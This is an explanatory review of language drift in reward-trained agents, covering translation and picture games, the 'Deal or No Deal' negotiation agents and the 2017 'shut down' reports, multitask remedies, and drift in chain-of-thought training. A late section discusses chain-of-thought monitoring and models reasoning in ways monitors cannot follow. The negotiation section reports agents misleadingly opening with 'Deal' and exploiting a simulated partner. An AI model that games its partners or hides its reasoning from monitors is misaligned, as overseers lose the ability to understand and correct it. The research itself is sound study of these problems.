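# Language drift under task reward, from communication games to chain-of-thought training

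## What language drift is and how it is measured

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two neural networks together to translate French into German by way of English. The first network had already learned to translate French into English, and the second translated its output into German. The joint training aimed only at correct German and put no constraint on the English. For a French picture caption whose human English version is "a child sitting on a rock formation", the first network produced "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". From that message, the second network produced the correct German for "a child is sitting on a rock".

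Language drift occurs when an agent's messages move away from the human language it first learned as further training improves the agent at something else. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) recounts that linguists used the word "drift" much earlier for slow, directional change in human languages. In machine learning, the change happens within a single training run, and researchers mostly treat it as a fault. They start agents in English so that people can talk to them or check what they are doing, and an agent that uses "punk" for "child" has lost much of that benefit even if its task scores have gone up.

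### The sender, the receiver and the two stages of training

Most of the experiments share a design that *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes as a game. A sender gets an observation $o$ and produces a message $m$, a string of words. A receiver gets the message and takes an action $a$. Both then get the same task reward $R(o,a)$, which scores only the outcome.

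In the translation case, $o$ is the French sentence, $m$ the English one and $a$ the German one. In a referential game, a common test in this field, the sender has a picture and the receiver must pick it out from among others, called distractors. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses a strategy game in which $o$ is the state of the battlefield, $m$ an order such as "attack with dragon", and $a$ the moves of the individual units. Papers also call the two agents speaker and listener, or instructor and executor.

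Training has two stages. During pretraining, the agents learn to imitate people by adjusting their weights to give a higher probability to the next word that a human actually wrote. Imitation produces fluent sentences that are often of little use. Lu and colleagues mention booking agents that recommend generic places when a user wants a restaurant. During fine-tuning, the agents play the game and their weights change to raise the task reward. Each agent's partner is normally another network, because learning from people would take far too many live conversations. Researchers sometimes freeze the receiver, keeping its weights fixed. If both agents learn, they can co-adapt, changing together until each responds correctly to the other and outsiders can no longer follow.

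### Why the reward is silent about wording

The usual method for the fine-tuning stage is a policy gradient, and the simplest version is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The sender draws a message at random from its own probabilities, the receiver acts on it, and the score comes back. A positive score makes that message more probable the next time the same observation turns up, and a negative score makes it less probable. If $\pi(m\mid o)$ is the probability that the sender gives to message $m$, the average direction of the update is

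$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(m\mid o)\big].$$

The second factor contains the message and determines what becomes more or less probable. $R(o,a)$, which does not contain the message, determines the direction and size of the change. Every word in a message gets the same score, whether or not it helped. Over many samples, the increases and decreases in a useless word's probability should roughly cancel, so training has no steady tendency to add or remove a second "sitting".

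The reward $R$ does not determine which language the agents use. If a sender and receiver play well, we can replace each of the sender's messages with another by a one-to-one rule and reverse the rule before the message reaches the receiver. The actions stay the same, and so does the reward. $R$ therefore gives English no advantage over any scrambled version of it, and English is favoured only because the agents started there. Freezing the receiver narrows this freedom but does not remove it, because the sender can still switch among messages that get the same response.

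Language drift does not depend on REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues also saw drift when they trained their sender with the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator, which passes the receiver's error signal back through the words to the sender.

### Putting the wording back into the objective

If the task reward ignores wording, the obvious repair is to add terms that do not. Most of the remedies that hold an agent to human language by training (supervised anchoring, for short) fit into one objective, which the sender's training tries to make as large as possible:

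$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(o,a)]}_{\text{task reward}}\;-\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(m\mid o)}{\pi_0(m\mid o)}\right]}_{\text{KL penalty}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(o,c)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(c\mid o)\big]}_{\text{supervised term}}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at zero, this is plain task training.

The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here $\pi_0$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the pretrained sender. If the trained sender gives a message a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.002, the ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta=0.1$ the message's reward falls by 0.46. Averaged over the sender's messages, the penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. *Language Model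 Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) calls it the standard method against drift. The penalty is also routinely used when training chatbots on human preferences, but there the reward comes from a model that takes the text itself as input, so wording can directly affect the reward, which it cannot do in these games.

The penalty measures distance from the starting model, which is not quite the same as bad English. A good sentence that the starting model would hardly ever have produced gets the same penalty as equally improbable gibberish.

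The supervised term continues the imitation training from the first stage. $D$ is a set of human examples, each pairing an observation with a sentence $c$ that a person wrote for it, and the term rewards the sender for continuing to assign high probability to those sentences. (Papers usually reverse the sign and minimize it as a loss.) It requires the human data throughout training, whereas the KL penalty requires only the old model.

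### Three kinds of drift

The usual classification comes from Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, who trained agents to describe pictures.

*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?", or a caption reads "it is camping camping".

*Semantic drift* is using a word or message to mean something other than what it ordinarily means. For example, one of the picture-describing agents used "tree" to mean the ground.

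*Pragmatic drift* is harder to spot because a trained partner interprets the messages differently from a person, even though they are fluent and true. One sender described its picture as "Mike has a hat". Mike also had a hat in the distractor picture, so a person could only guess, but the trained receiver picked the right one. The phrase had acquired some further meaning for the two networks. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that it might have meant a yellow hat, or something as alien as pixel brightness.

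Papers use different terms for the kinds of drift. Lee and colleagues call structural drift "syntactic", and Lu and colleagues call their third kind "functional drift". Their example is an agent that agrees to one deal and then carries out another, which is a mismatch between what the agent says and what it does more than between two readings of a sentence. One message can also contain more than one kind of drift. The message about the child on the rock has both structural drift ("sitting sitting on on") and semantic drift ("punk").

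### How researchers measure it

BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares a message with a reference sentence written by a person. It counts how many of the message's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalizes messages that are too short. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. Against "a child sitting on a rock formation", the drifted message gets credit for four of its eight words, two of its seven word pairs and none of its longer sequences. Broken grammar and wrong words both lower the score, so a drop does not show which kind of drift has occurred. BLEU also underrates good paraphrases, and it cannot be used without written references.

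Negative log-likelihood needs no references. A separate language model, trained on ordinary text, assigns a probability to each word of the message given the words before it, and the measure is

$$-\sum_i \log p_{\text{LM}}(m_i\mid m_1,\dots,m_{i-1}).$$

High values mean improbable English, so this measure tests for structural drift, but it doesn't test whether the message fits the situation. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that should convey two elephants and a lion but instead produces a sentence about democracy being a political system, which the language model would still score as probable English.

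Lu and colleagues measure semantic drift with image retrieval. A ranking model, trained beforehand to match pictures with captions, uses the agent's message to pick out the original picture from among 19 distractors, so chance accuracy is 5%. The ranker was not trained in the game, so it cannot have learned the agents' private code. It may well still pick the right picture when the grammar is bad but the nouns are right, which is a reason to report retrieval accuracy alongside negative log-likelihood rather than instead of it.

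"Mike has a hat" would score well on all of these measures because it is good English, is true of the picture, and might even match a reference caption word for word. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore estimate pragmatic drift from behaviour by subtracting the success rate of human receivers from that of the receiver that trained with the sender. A positive gap means that the trained receiver gets information from the messages that people do not. The gap isolates pragmatic drift only when the messages are otherwise sound, since gibberish also produces a gap. Measuring it also requires recruiting people to play the game.

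### Languages that never were human

In a related field, called emergent language or emergent communication, agents start with no human language and have to invent a code from meaningless symbols. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) defines the field by the absence of pretraining. An invented language cannot drift from English because it was never English, so calling it "drifted" confuses two different findings.

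*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) provides useful evidence about what task reward favours when nothing else shapes the language. It describes a question-and-answer game with 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. One agent had to find out two of these attributes by questioning another agent that could see the object. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as codes for whole objects. Rewards in training were close to perfect, but the pair succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects held back from training. The researchers then cut the vocabularies to 3 symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, which seemed exactly enough for the attributes and their values, but a symbol's meaning still changed with its position in the dialogue.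 Symbols with one stable meaning each appeared only after the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between turns.

So success at a task does not by itself lead to anything like human language. These experiments cannot show how far or how fast a pretrained agent will move away from English.

### The same gap in the training of reasoning

Current language models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad: the model writes down an intermediate result and then takes that note back in as input for the next step. Developers train this reasoning largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) puts the definition, the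 final answer alone determines the reward. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the correct answer, the quantity that training raises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses this formulation. The chain of thought $z$ plays the role that the message played in the communication games. It comes between an input and a scored output, and it affects the score only by changing the probability of the right answer. Here, a single network acts as both sender and receiver.

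Sullivan and Koller define drift in this setting as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. They prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on drift and outcome reward does not, though a given run may still drift very little. Nobody can compute the divergence, because nobody has the full distribution of human language, so they measure legibility, meaning how well a person or another model can follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, show the fragments to other models without the question, and record how often those models guess the first model's final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other definitions of legibility, including whether a human can read and follow the text, with an AI judge used in place of the human.

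Language drift matters in practice because it affects supervision. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reasoning in human language gives overseers a chance to catch an intention to misbehave, but warned that this chance may be fragile. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced model now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that monitoring will get harder as models grow more capable, based on how well they can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Drift is a separate problem from both of these abilities, since a chain of thought can leave out what a monitor needs while staying in perfect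 English.

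## Negotiating agents trained against a fixed partner

The first demonstration of language drift in neural language models came from a bargaining game in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), according to *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2022). Lewis and colleagues wanted agents that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. When the agents' language drifted, they changed the training to contain it.

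### The game and the training

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and exchange messages to decide who gets what. Each player has private values for the items. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. When one player signals that they have reached a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if their entries conflict or the players give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

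In one game, a human and an agent had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. The human valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. The agent held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, while the human took the balls and scored 6.

In negotiation, each player both sends and receives messages, and the two players' rewards differ. A player gains from being understood, since a misunderstanding leaves both with no reward, but also gains whenever the other player concedes.

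Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The players reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average. In the first stage of training, a recurrent neural network learned to predict these dialogues word by word, given one player's items and values. The resulting agent was fluent, partly because it copied its training data, where 76% of its messages in games against itself also occurred. It was also too willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so a model trained to imitate people will often assign a higher probability to accepting.

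The second stage used REINFORCE. If the agent scored $r$ in a dialogue of length $T$, the word it wrote at position $t$ got the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of earlier scores and $\gamma=0.95$. Subtracting $\mu$ makes the words of a below-average deal less probable, even though no score is negative. The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives less weight to early words, so a word 20 places before the end gets about 36% of the weight of the last one.

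### The two safeguards

Lewis and colleagues trained their negotiating agent against a fixed copy of the supervised model, a design that later picture-describing games also used. They explain the choice in one sentence, reporting that the language diverged from human language when they updated both agents. They give no measurements or sample messages from those runs, which is weak evidence for a result that later papers cite as the first demonstration of drift.

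They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. This alternates the supervised term from the general objective with the reward term instead of summing them. The learning rate was 0.5 for the supervised updates and 0.1 for the reinforcement updates, and they capped the size of the gradients in both cases. A single supervised update could therefore move the weights about as far as the four reinforcement updates together.

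They report no run with only one of the safeguards, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Later researchers ran more systematic tests of mixing supervised and reward training.

### Better scores against the model, worse against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on pools and values held out from training. Two of the agents used *rollouts* to plan during play. Such an agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average result. The table lists the agent's score first and its opponent's second.

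| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people | Deals reached with people | Against people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 vs. 7.6 |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 vs. 7.5 |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 vs. 7.4 |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 vs. 7.1 |

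Reward training clearly helped the agent against the kind of partner it had practised on, but lowered its average score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent got slightly better deals when it reached agreement, but it did so less often. If it had kept the supervised agent's agreement rate, it would have averaged about 4.9. Its human opponents' average score also fell, from 5.8 to 5.0.

Lewis and colleagues write in their introduction that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform supervised agents in negotiations with humans. For reward training alone, this holds only if failed negotiations are excluded, and then only by 6.4 to 6.2. With failures counted, even the reward-trained agent with rollouts averaged 4.6 against people, just below the 4.7 of the supervised agent without them. In the abstract, they more carefully credit rollouts with the dramatic improvement. Rollouts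 did raise the supervised agent's score against people to 5.2.

The English itself changed little. Lewis and colleagues measured how well each agent predicted messages written by people, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Perplexity rose from 5.47 for the supervised agent to 5.86 for the reward-trained one, an increase of about 7%. On a second test, which ranked the real human message among 2,083 candidates, the reward-trained agent did very slightly better than the supervised one. Lewis and colleagues add that higher perplexity can reflect a different bargaining strategy as well as worse language.

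The agent's English stayed close to human English, but its results with people got worse because it had trained against a frozen partner that imitated messages people had written to each other. The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitator often gave in, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

The agent that combined reward training with rollouts also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models used these words to get offers accepted because, in human dialogues, they usually come at the end, when the other side rarely keeps bargaining. This looks like a small case of semantic drift, in which "Deal" stopped meaning acceptance because of an effect it had on one receiver but not on people. Freezing the receiver prevents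 the two agents from inventing a code together, but the sender can still learn to exploit the receiver's weaknesses.

### The "shut down" story of 2017

The abandoned runs, in which both agents learned, became far better known than the paper. Facebook, where most of the team worked, mentioned in a blog post of 14 June 2017 that such agents had developed their own language for negotiating and that the researchers had therefore kept one of the two fixed. A month later the magazine Fast Co. Design printed a sample. An agent called Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else", and one called Alice replied that balls "have zero to me to me to me", with several more repeats. As the story grew, the Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports attributed the decision to fear, according to Kahn (2026) in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top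 Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*.

Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could communicate with people, so when the bots did not use English normally, it stopped those experiments and added techniques to correct the problem. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* quotes a Facebook spokesperson who likewise said that the researchers had not set out to study a private language. Facebook's June post supports these accounts. It already described both the fixed partner and the training on humanlike language, so the researchers had changed their method before the alarming headlines appeared.

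It is less clear how far the agents' repetition amounted to a language. Lewis told Snopes that they had a simple one "in some sense". Co-author Dhruv Batra compared it to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something, and Kahn translates a version of Bob's line as a claim to three items. *Deal or No Deal?* does not test whether repetition indicated quantity, for example by changing the number of repeats and checking whether the partner hands over a different number of items. Since task reward does not consistently penalize useless words, some of the repeats may have meant nothing.

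### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) happened to run one of the missing comparisons in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Using the code from *Deal or No Deal?*, they trained agents against a fixed partner without the supervised updates. People then chatted with the agents and rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The supervised agent got 3.8, and the agent trained to maximize its own score got 1.7. Agents trained this way typically settled on an offer and kept repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball". A fixed partner was evidently not enough to keep the conversation natural. However, the rating mixes language quality with conduct, since "i need the ball" is good English and only the repetition is odd.

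To keep the reward from distorting the agent's language, He et al. split the agent into a parser, a manager and a generator. The parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a rough move, so that "I am willing to pay $15" becomes *propose(price=15)*. The manager, a neural network, takes the moves so far and picks the next one from fewer than ten types, together with any price or items. The generator then retrieves a sentence that a person wrote at a similar point in a human dialogue and fills in the details. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can make the agent propose more often or concede less, but it cannot make the agent produce sentences like Bob's.

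In the negotiation over books, hats and balls, reward training lowered this agent's rating from 3.2 to 2.8, a much smaller drop than for the agent that chose its own words. But it also reduced the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal from 67% to 38%, about as low as the other agent's 33%. The manager had learned to insist on its offer. He et al. attribute this to the simulated partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas real people got annoyed.

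Protecting the wording therefore did not fix the second problem from *Deal or No Deal?*, since the agent had still adapted to a partner that was a poor substitute for a person. He et al. got better results by replacing part of the manager with hand-written rules that made it give up the item it could best spare when the two sides disagreed. That agent got a rating of 4.2 and reached a deal 72% of the time, close to the 4.6 and 78% for human partners. This design requires someone to list the possible moves in advance, which is easy for haggling and much harder for open-ended conversation.

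### Does competition make drift worse?

Negotiation may encourage more language drift than cooperative games do, because a negotiator benefits from any message that wins a concession, whether or not it informs anyone. In a cooperative game, the sender benefits when the receiver learns the truth, and ordinary English already conveys it well.

Noukhovitch gave a short talk called "Competition exacerbates Language Drift" at a 2022 workshop, *Machine Learning and the Evolution of Language*. The workshop's online schedule lists the title without a method or results, so it provides no evidence for the claim. In the paper on KL regularization from the same year, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents on the fully cooperative French–English–German translation game. Plain REINFORCE caused little drift there, and they concluded that earlier papers had overstated the problem. The small amount of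 drift would fit the talk's title, but they did not test a competitive game for comparison. Drift does not require competition, since the same cooperative game produced "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken".

Ratings from He and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because they also trained word-by-word agents to make the two players' scores equal. In the game with books, hats and balls, agents trained for fairness were rated 3.2, against 1.7 for selfish agents. In a second game, where a buyer and a seller haggled over goods from Craigslist, the ratings were almost the same, at 1.8 and 1.7. Agents rewarded for keeping the conversation going did no better than the selfish ones in the first game and only slightly better in the second. A selfish goal may lower ratings in some games, but agents also became repetitive without one.

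Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied the degree of competition directly. They used the game from *Deal or No Deal?* and gave each player the reward

$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,$$

where $X$ is the player's own item score and $Y$ is the other player's. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original game, $\lambda=1$ makes it fully cooperative, and $\lambda=-1$ makes one player's gain exactly the other's loss. Two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, played 500 games per round. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores, for up to ten rounds.

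In the original game, the dialogues got shorter and the vocabulary tended to shrink. In the cooperative game, the dialogues got longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, perhaps because partners who share a score gain from telling each other everything. A smaller vocabulary is not necessarily drift, and people could still bargain with both models. Average scores with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the original game and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative game, where the maximum is 19.

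With $\lambda=-1$, the copies learned to reach deals with each other but routinely failed to reach them with people. These failures look like co-adaptation, but the scoring could also explain them. Any unequal deal gives one player a negative score, and that player does better by refusing and taking zero.

The gains with people are surprising given the results of *Deal or No Deal?*, because both players changed together and the main runs used no human dialogues to keep them using English. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, or that changing together may harm stronger language models less. They also suggest that a model trained on text by many writers may act somewhat like a population of partners.

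## Why meanings can flip, and how several tasks or partners prevent it

If a sender and a receiver both swap the meanings of two words, they understand each other as well as before, and only a third party would notice. Giving the receiver more tasks or more partners adds a third party to the training. Jacob and colleagues proved that a second task can stop such a swap in a game small enough to solve on paper, then tested the idea in a full strategy game. Other researchers found a similar remedy by experiment, mostly with agents that talk about pictures.

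### A game with two messages

An instructor (the sender) sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor (the receiver) reads the message without seeing the shape and pushes a red or a blue button. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

Each agent has one adjustable parameter. The instructor names the right button ("push red" for a triangle, "push blue" for a square) with probability $\theta_I$. The executor pushes the button named in the message with probability $\theta_E$. An executor with $\theta_E$ above ½ mostly follows English, and Jacob and colleagues count a drop from above ½ to below it during training as semantic drift.

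The pair can succeed in two ways. Either the instructor names the right button and the executor pushes it, or the instructor names the wrong button and the executor pushes the other one. The expected reward is therefore

$$J=\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

The second term makes drift possible, because two errors that cancel earn as much as two correct moves. Training moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of $J$:

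$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_I}=2\theta_E-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_E}=2\theta_I-1.$$

Whether training moves an agent toward or away from English depends only on the other agent. The instructor moves toward English if the executor mostly follows it, and the executor moves away from English if the instructor mostly names the wrong button.

To see where this leads, Jacob and colleagues let the training steps become infinitely small, which turns the updates into a smooth motion called a gradient flow. They use half of the slopes above, which only changes the unit of time:

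$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12.$$

Write $x=\theta_I-\frac12$ and $y=\theta_E-\frac12$ for the distances from one half, with $x_0$ and $y_0$ as their starting values. Adding the two equations shows that $x+y$ grows like $e^{t}$, and subtracting them shows that $y-x$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$. So

$$\theta_E(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[(x_0+y_0)e^{t}+(y_0-x_0)e^{-t}\big],$$

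and the formula for $\theta_I$ is the same with a minus sign before the last term. After a while only the growing term matters, and its sign is the sign of $x_0+y_0$, which equals $\theta_I+\theta_E-1$ at the start. If the starting parameters sum to more than 1, both rise to 1 and the agents use English. If they sum to less than 1, both fall to 0 and each message ends up meaning the opposite of what it says. (The formula stops applying when one parameter reaches 0 or 1, but the other parameter then follows it to the same end.)

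If the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2, they sum to 0.9, which is below 1, so they reverse. The executor crosses one half when $0.1e^{t}=0.5e^{-t}$, which gives $t=\frac12\ln 5\approx0.80$. Until then the instructor improves, from 0.2 to about 0.28, but too slowly to prevent the reversal, and afterwards both fall. The expected reward rises throughout, from 0.38 at the start to 0.5 at the crossing and 1 at the end, so someone watching only the reward would see a normal, successful training run.

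If the instructor starts at 0.4, the sum is 1.1 and the meaning does not flip. The executor falls from 0.70 to about 0.67 before the instructor passes 0.5 at $t\approx0.55$, and then both rise to 1.

Two agents that both start above one half can never reverse in this game, since their starting values sum to more than 1. The result applies to pairs in which one agent starts badly, such as a pretrained executor and an instructor that has learned little English. It does not explain why two well-pretrained agents drift, as they did when translating from French to German through English. Perhaps the same race happens separately for each word that a sender has barely learned, but a game with two messages can't show that.

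### Adding a task with the opposite reward

Now add a second task in which triangles need the blue button and squares the red one. It has its own instructor, and the same executor serves both. Let $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ be the probabilities that the original-task instructor and the reversed-task instructor send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Those messages name the right button in the original task and the wrong one in the reversed task. If training raises the average reward over both tasks, the equations become

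$$\frac{d\theta_{I1}}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(\theta_E-\tfrac12\big),\qquad \frac{d\theta_{I2}}{dt}=-\tfrac12\big(\theta_E-\tfrac12\big),\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(\theta_{I1}-\theta_{I2}\big).$$

The executor now responds only to the difference between the two instructors. Suppose both instructors start at 0.2. The original-task instructor names the wrong button 80% of the time, which pushes the executor away from English. The reversed-task instructor gives the same instructions, but they are right 80% of the time in its task, so it pushes the executor back toward English equally strongly. The executor therefore stays at 0.7 at first. Because it mostly follows English, $\theta_{I1}$ rises and $\theta_{I2}$ falls. Their difference becomes positive, and the executor's value starts to rise.

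For instructors that start alike, the solution is

$$\theta_E(t)=\tfrac12+\big(\theta_E(0)-\tfrac12\big)\cosh\!\big(t/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\cosh u$ is the average of $e^{u}$ and $e^{-u}$ and is never less than 1. An executor that starts above one half therefore never moves toward it, and the instructors' starting value does not appear in the formula at all. At $t=1$ the executor that began at 0.7 stands at about 0.75. With the original task alone and an instructor at 0.2, it would by then have fallen to about 0.46.

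### How far the proof reaches

The protection comes from the conflict between the tasks. If both tasks had the same reward, both instructors would push the executor in the same direction, and the executor at 0.7 with instructors at 0.2 would still reverse. Real tasks are rarely exact opposites, and the proof does not cover tasks that partly agree.

The instructors also have to start nearly alike. By the same equations, the executor reverses if $\theta_{I2}$ starts above $\theta_{I1}$ by more than $\sqrt2\,(\theta_E-\frac12)$. For an executor at 0.7, this threshold is about 0.28, so it would reverse if $\theta_{I1}$ started at 0.2 and $\theta_{I2}$ at 0.6. With those values, each instructor names the wrong button for its own task more often than not. Similar starting points are easier to arrange in practice than opposite tasks, since researchers can start every instructor as a copy of one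 pretrained model.

Jacob and colleagues stress that their use of one parameter per agent assumes a lot. Their instructor cannot send "push red" for both shapes, and their executor cannot learn one message well and the other badly. The gradient flow also leaves out the random sampling of real training. Structural drift cannot occur because the two messages are fixed.

Keeping English does not reduce the reward in this game, because the English convention and the reversed one both reach a reward of 1. But Sullivan and Koller prove that when a language model's reasoning is trained with outcome reward, limiting drift also limits the expected reward.

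### The test in a strategy game

For a more realistic test, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the enemy's town centre. The instructor picks one of the 500 orders that human players gave most often, and the executor turns it into moves for every unit. Since the orders are fixed sentences written by people, only their meanings can drift. Both agents first learned to imitate human players from 5,392 games in which one person gave orders and another carried them out. They then trained together against rule-based opponents, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

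The extra tasks were versions of the game that changed which units beat which. For instance, archers work best against dragons in the original rules, while swordmen work best in variant D. A good instructor has to give different orders in each version, but an order to build archers should mean the same thing in all of them. One executor trained only on the original rules, with one instructor. The multitask executor trained on the original rules and variants B and C, with a separate instructor for each.

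The researchers then paired these executors with instructors they had never worked with. One was the "cloned" instructor, which had learned only by imitating people, so it still used the orders as people do. Others had trained by reward on variants D, E and F. The table gives the percentage of games won, and "3×" means three times as many training games per version.

| Instructor and rules | Single-task executor | Single-task, 3× | Multitask executor | Multitask, 3× |
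|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner, original rules | 65.7 | 86.9 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| Cloned instructor, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Unfamiliar instructor, variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Unfamiliar instructor, variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| Unfamiliar instructor, variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

With the cloned instructor, the multitask executor won 60.7% of games and the single-task executor won 48.4%. Jacob and colleagues take this as a sign of less semantic drift. But the multitask executor had trained on three versions of the game, and so had played three times as many games. The fairer comparison is with a single-task executor trained for three times as long. The multitask executor's lead over that one was 1.5 points with the cloned instructor and between 2 and 4 points on the variants. When each executor played the original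 rules with its own partner, the longer-trained single-task executor won 86.9% of games and the multitask executor won 76.5%.

Win rates also reflect both how well an executor understands orders and how well it fights. Longer training gave the single-task executor more time to drift, yet its win rate with the cloned instructor rose from 48.4% to 59.2%, presumably because it fought better. Switching from its own partner to the cloned instructor lowered the standard single-task executor's win rate by about 17 percentage points and the multitask executor's by about 16. Some of that loss must come from the cloned instructor's weaker strategy. The orders clearly mattered, though, since the multitask executor won only 33.2% of games on variant D when an instructor gave orders at random.

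In a more direct test, the researchers sampled orders that named a unit, such as "build archer", and recorded which unit the executor trained. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all the unit names, came to 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Multitask training therefore reduced the confusion by about a third, but much of it remained. Each name can add at most 1 to the total, so 1.98 is roughly what an executor would score if it always got two names wrong and the rest right. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may come from poor imitation rather than drift.

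The meaning of "swordman" drifted more than that of other words because spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen wins more games. In the two-message game both conventions earn the same reward, but here one particular mistranslation earns more. A rule change that made spearmen less useful would remove that advantage.

### Picture-guessing bots and their human partners

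Different partners may do some of the same work as different tasks. Much of the early evidence comes from a game that Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. A questioner gets a one-sentence caption of a hidden picture and asks about it over ten rounds. An answerer sees the picture and replies. After each round the questioner guesses a long list of numbers that stands for the picture, and both agents get a reward equal to the reduction in error:

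$$r_t=\ell(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\ell(\hat y_t,y),$$

where $y$ is the true list, $\hat y_t$ the guess after round $t$, and $\ell$ the distance between them. Over a whole dialogue the terms in the middle cancel, leaving only the difference between the first guess and the last. The researchers made the agents use words partly because an answerer that could send numbers would simply send $y$.

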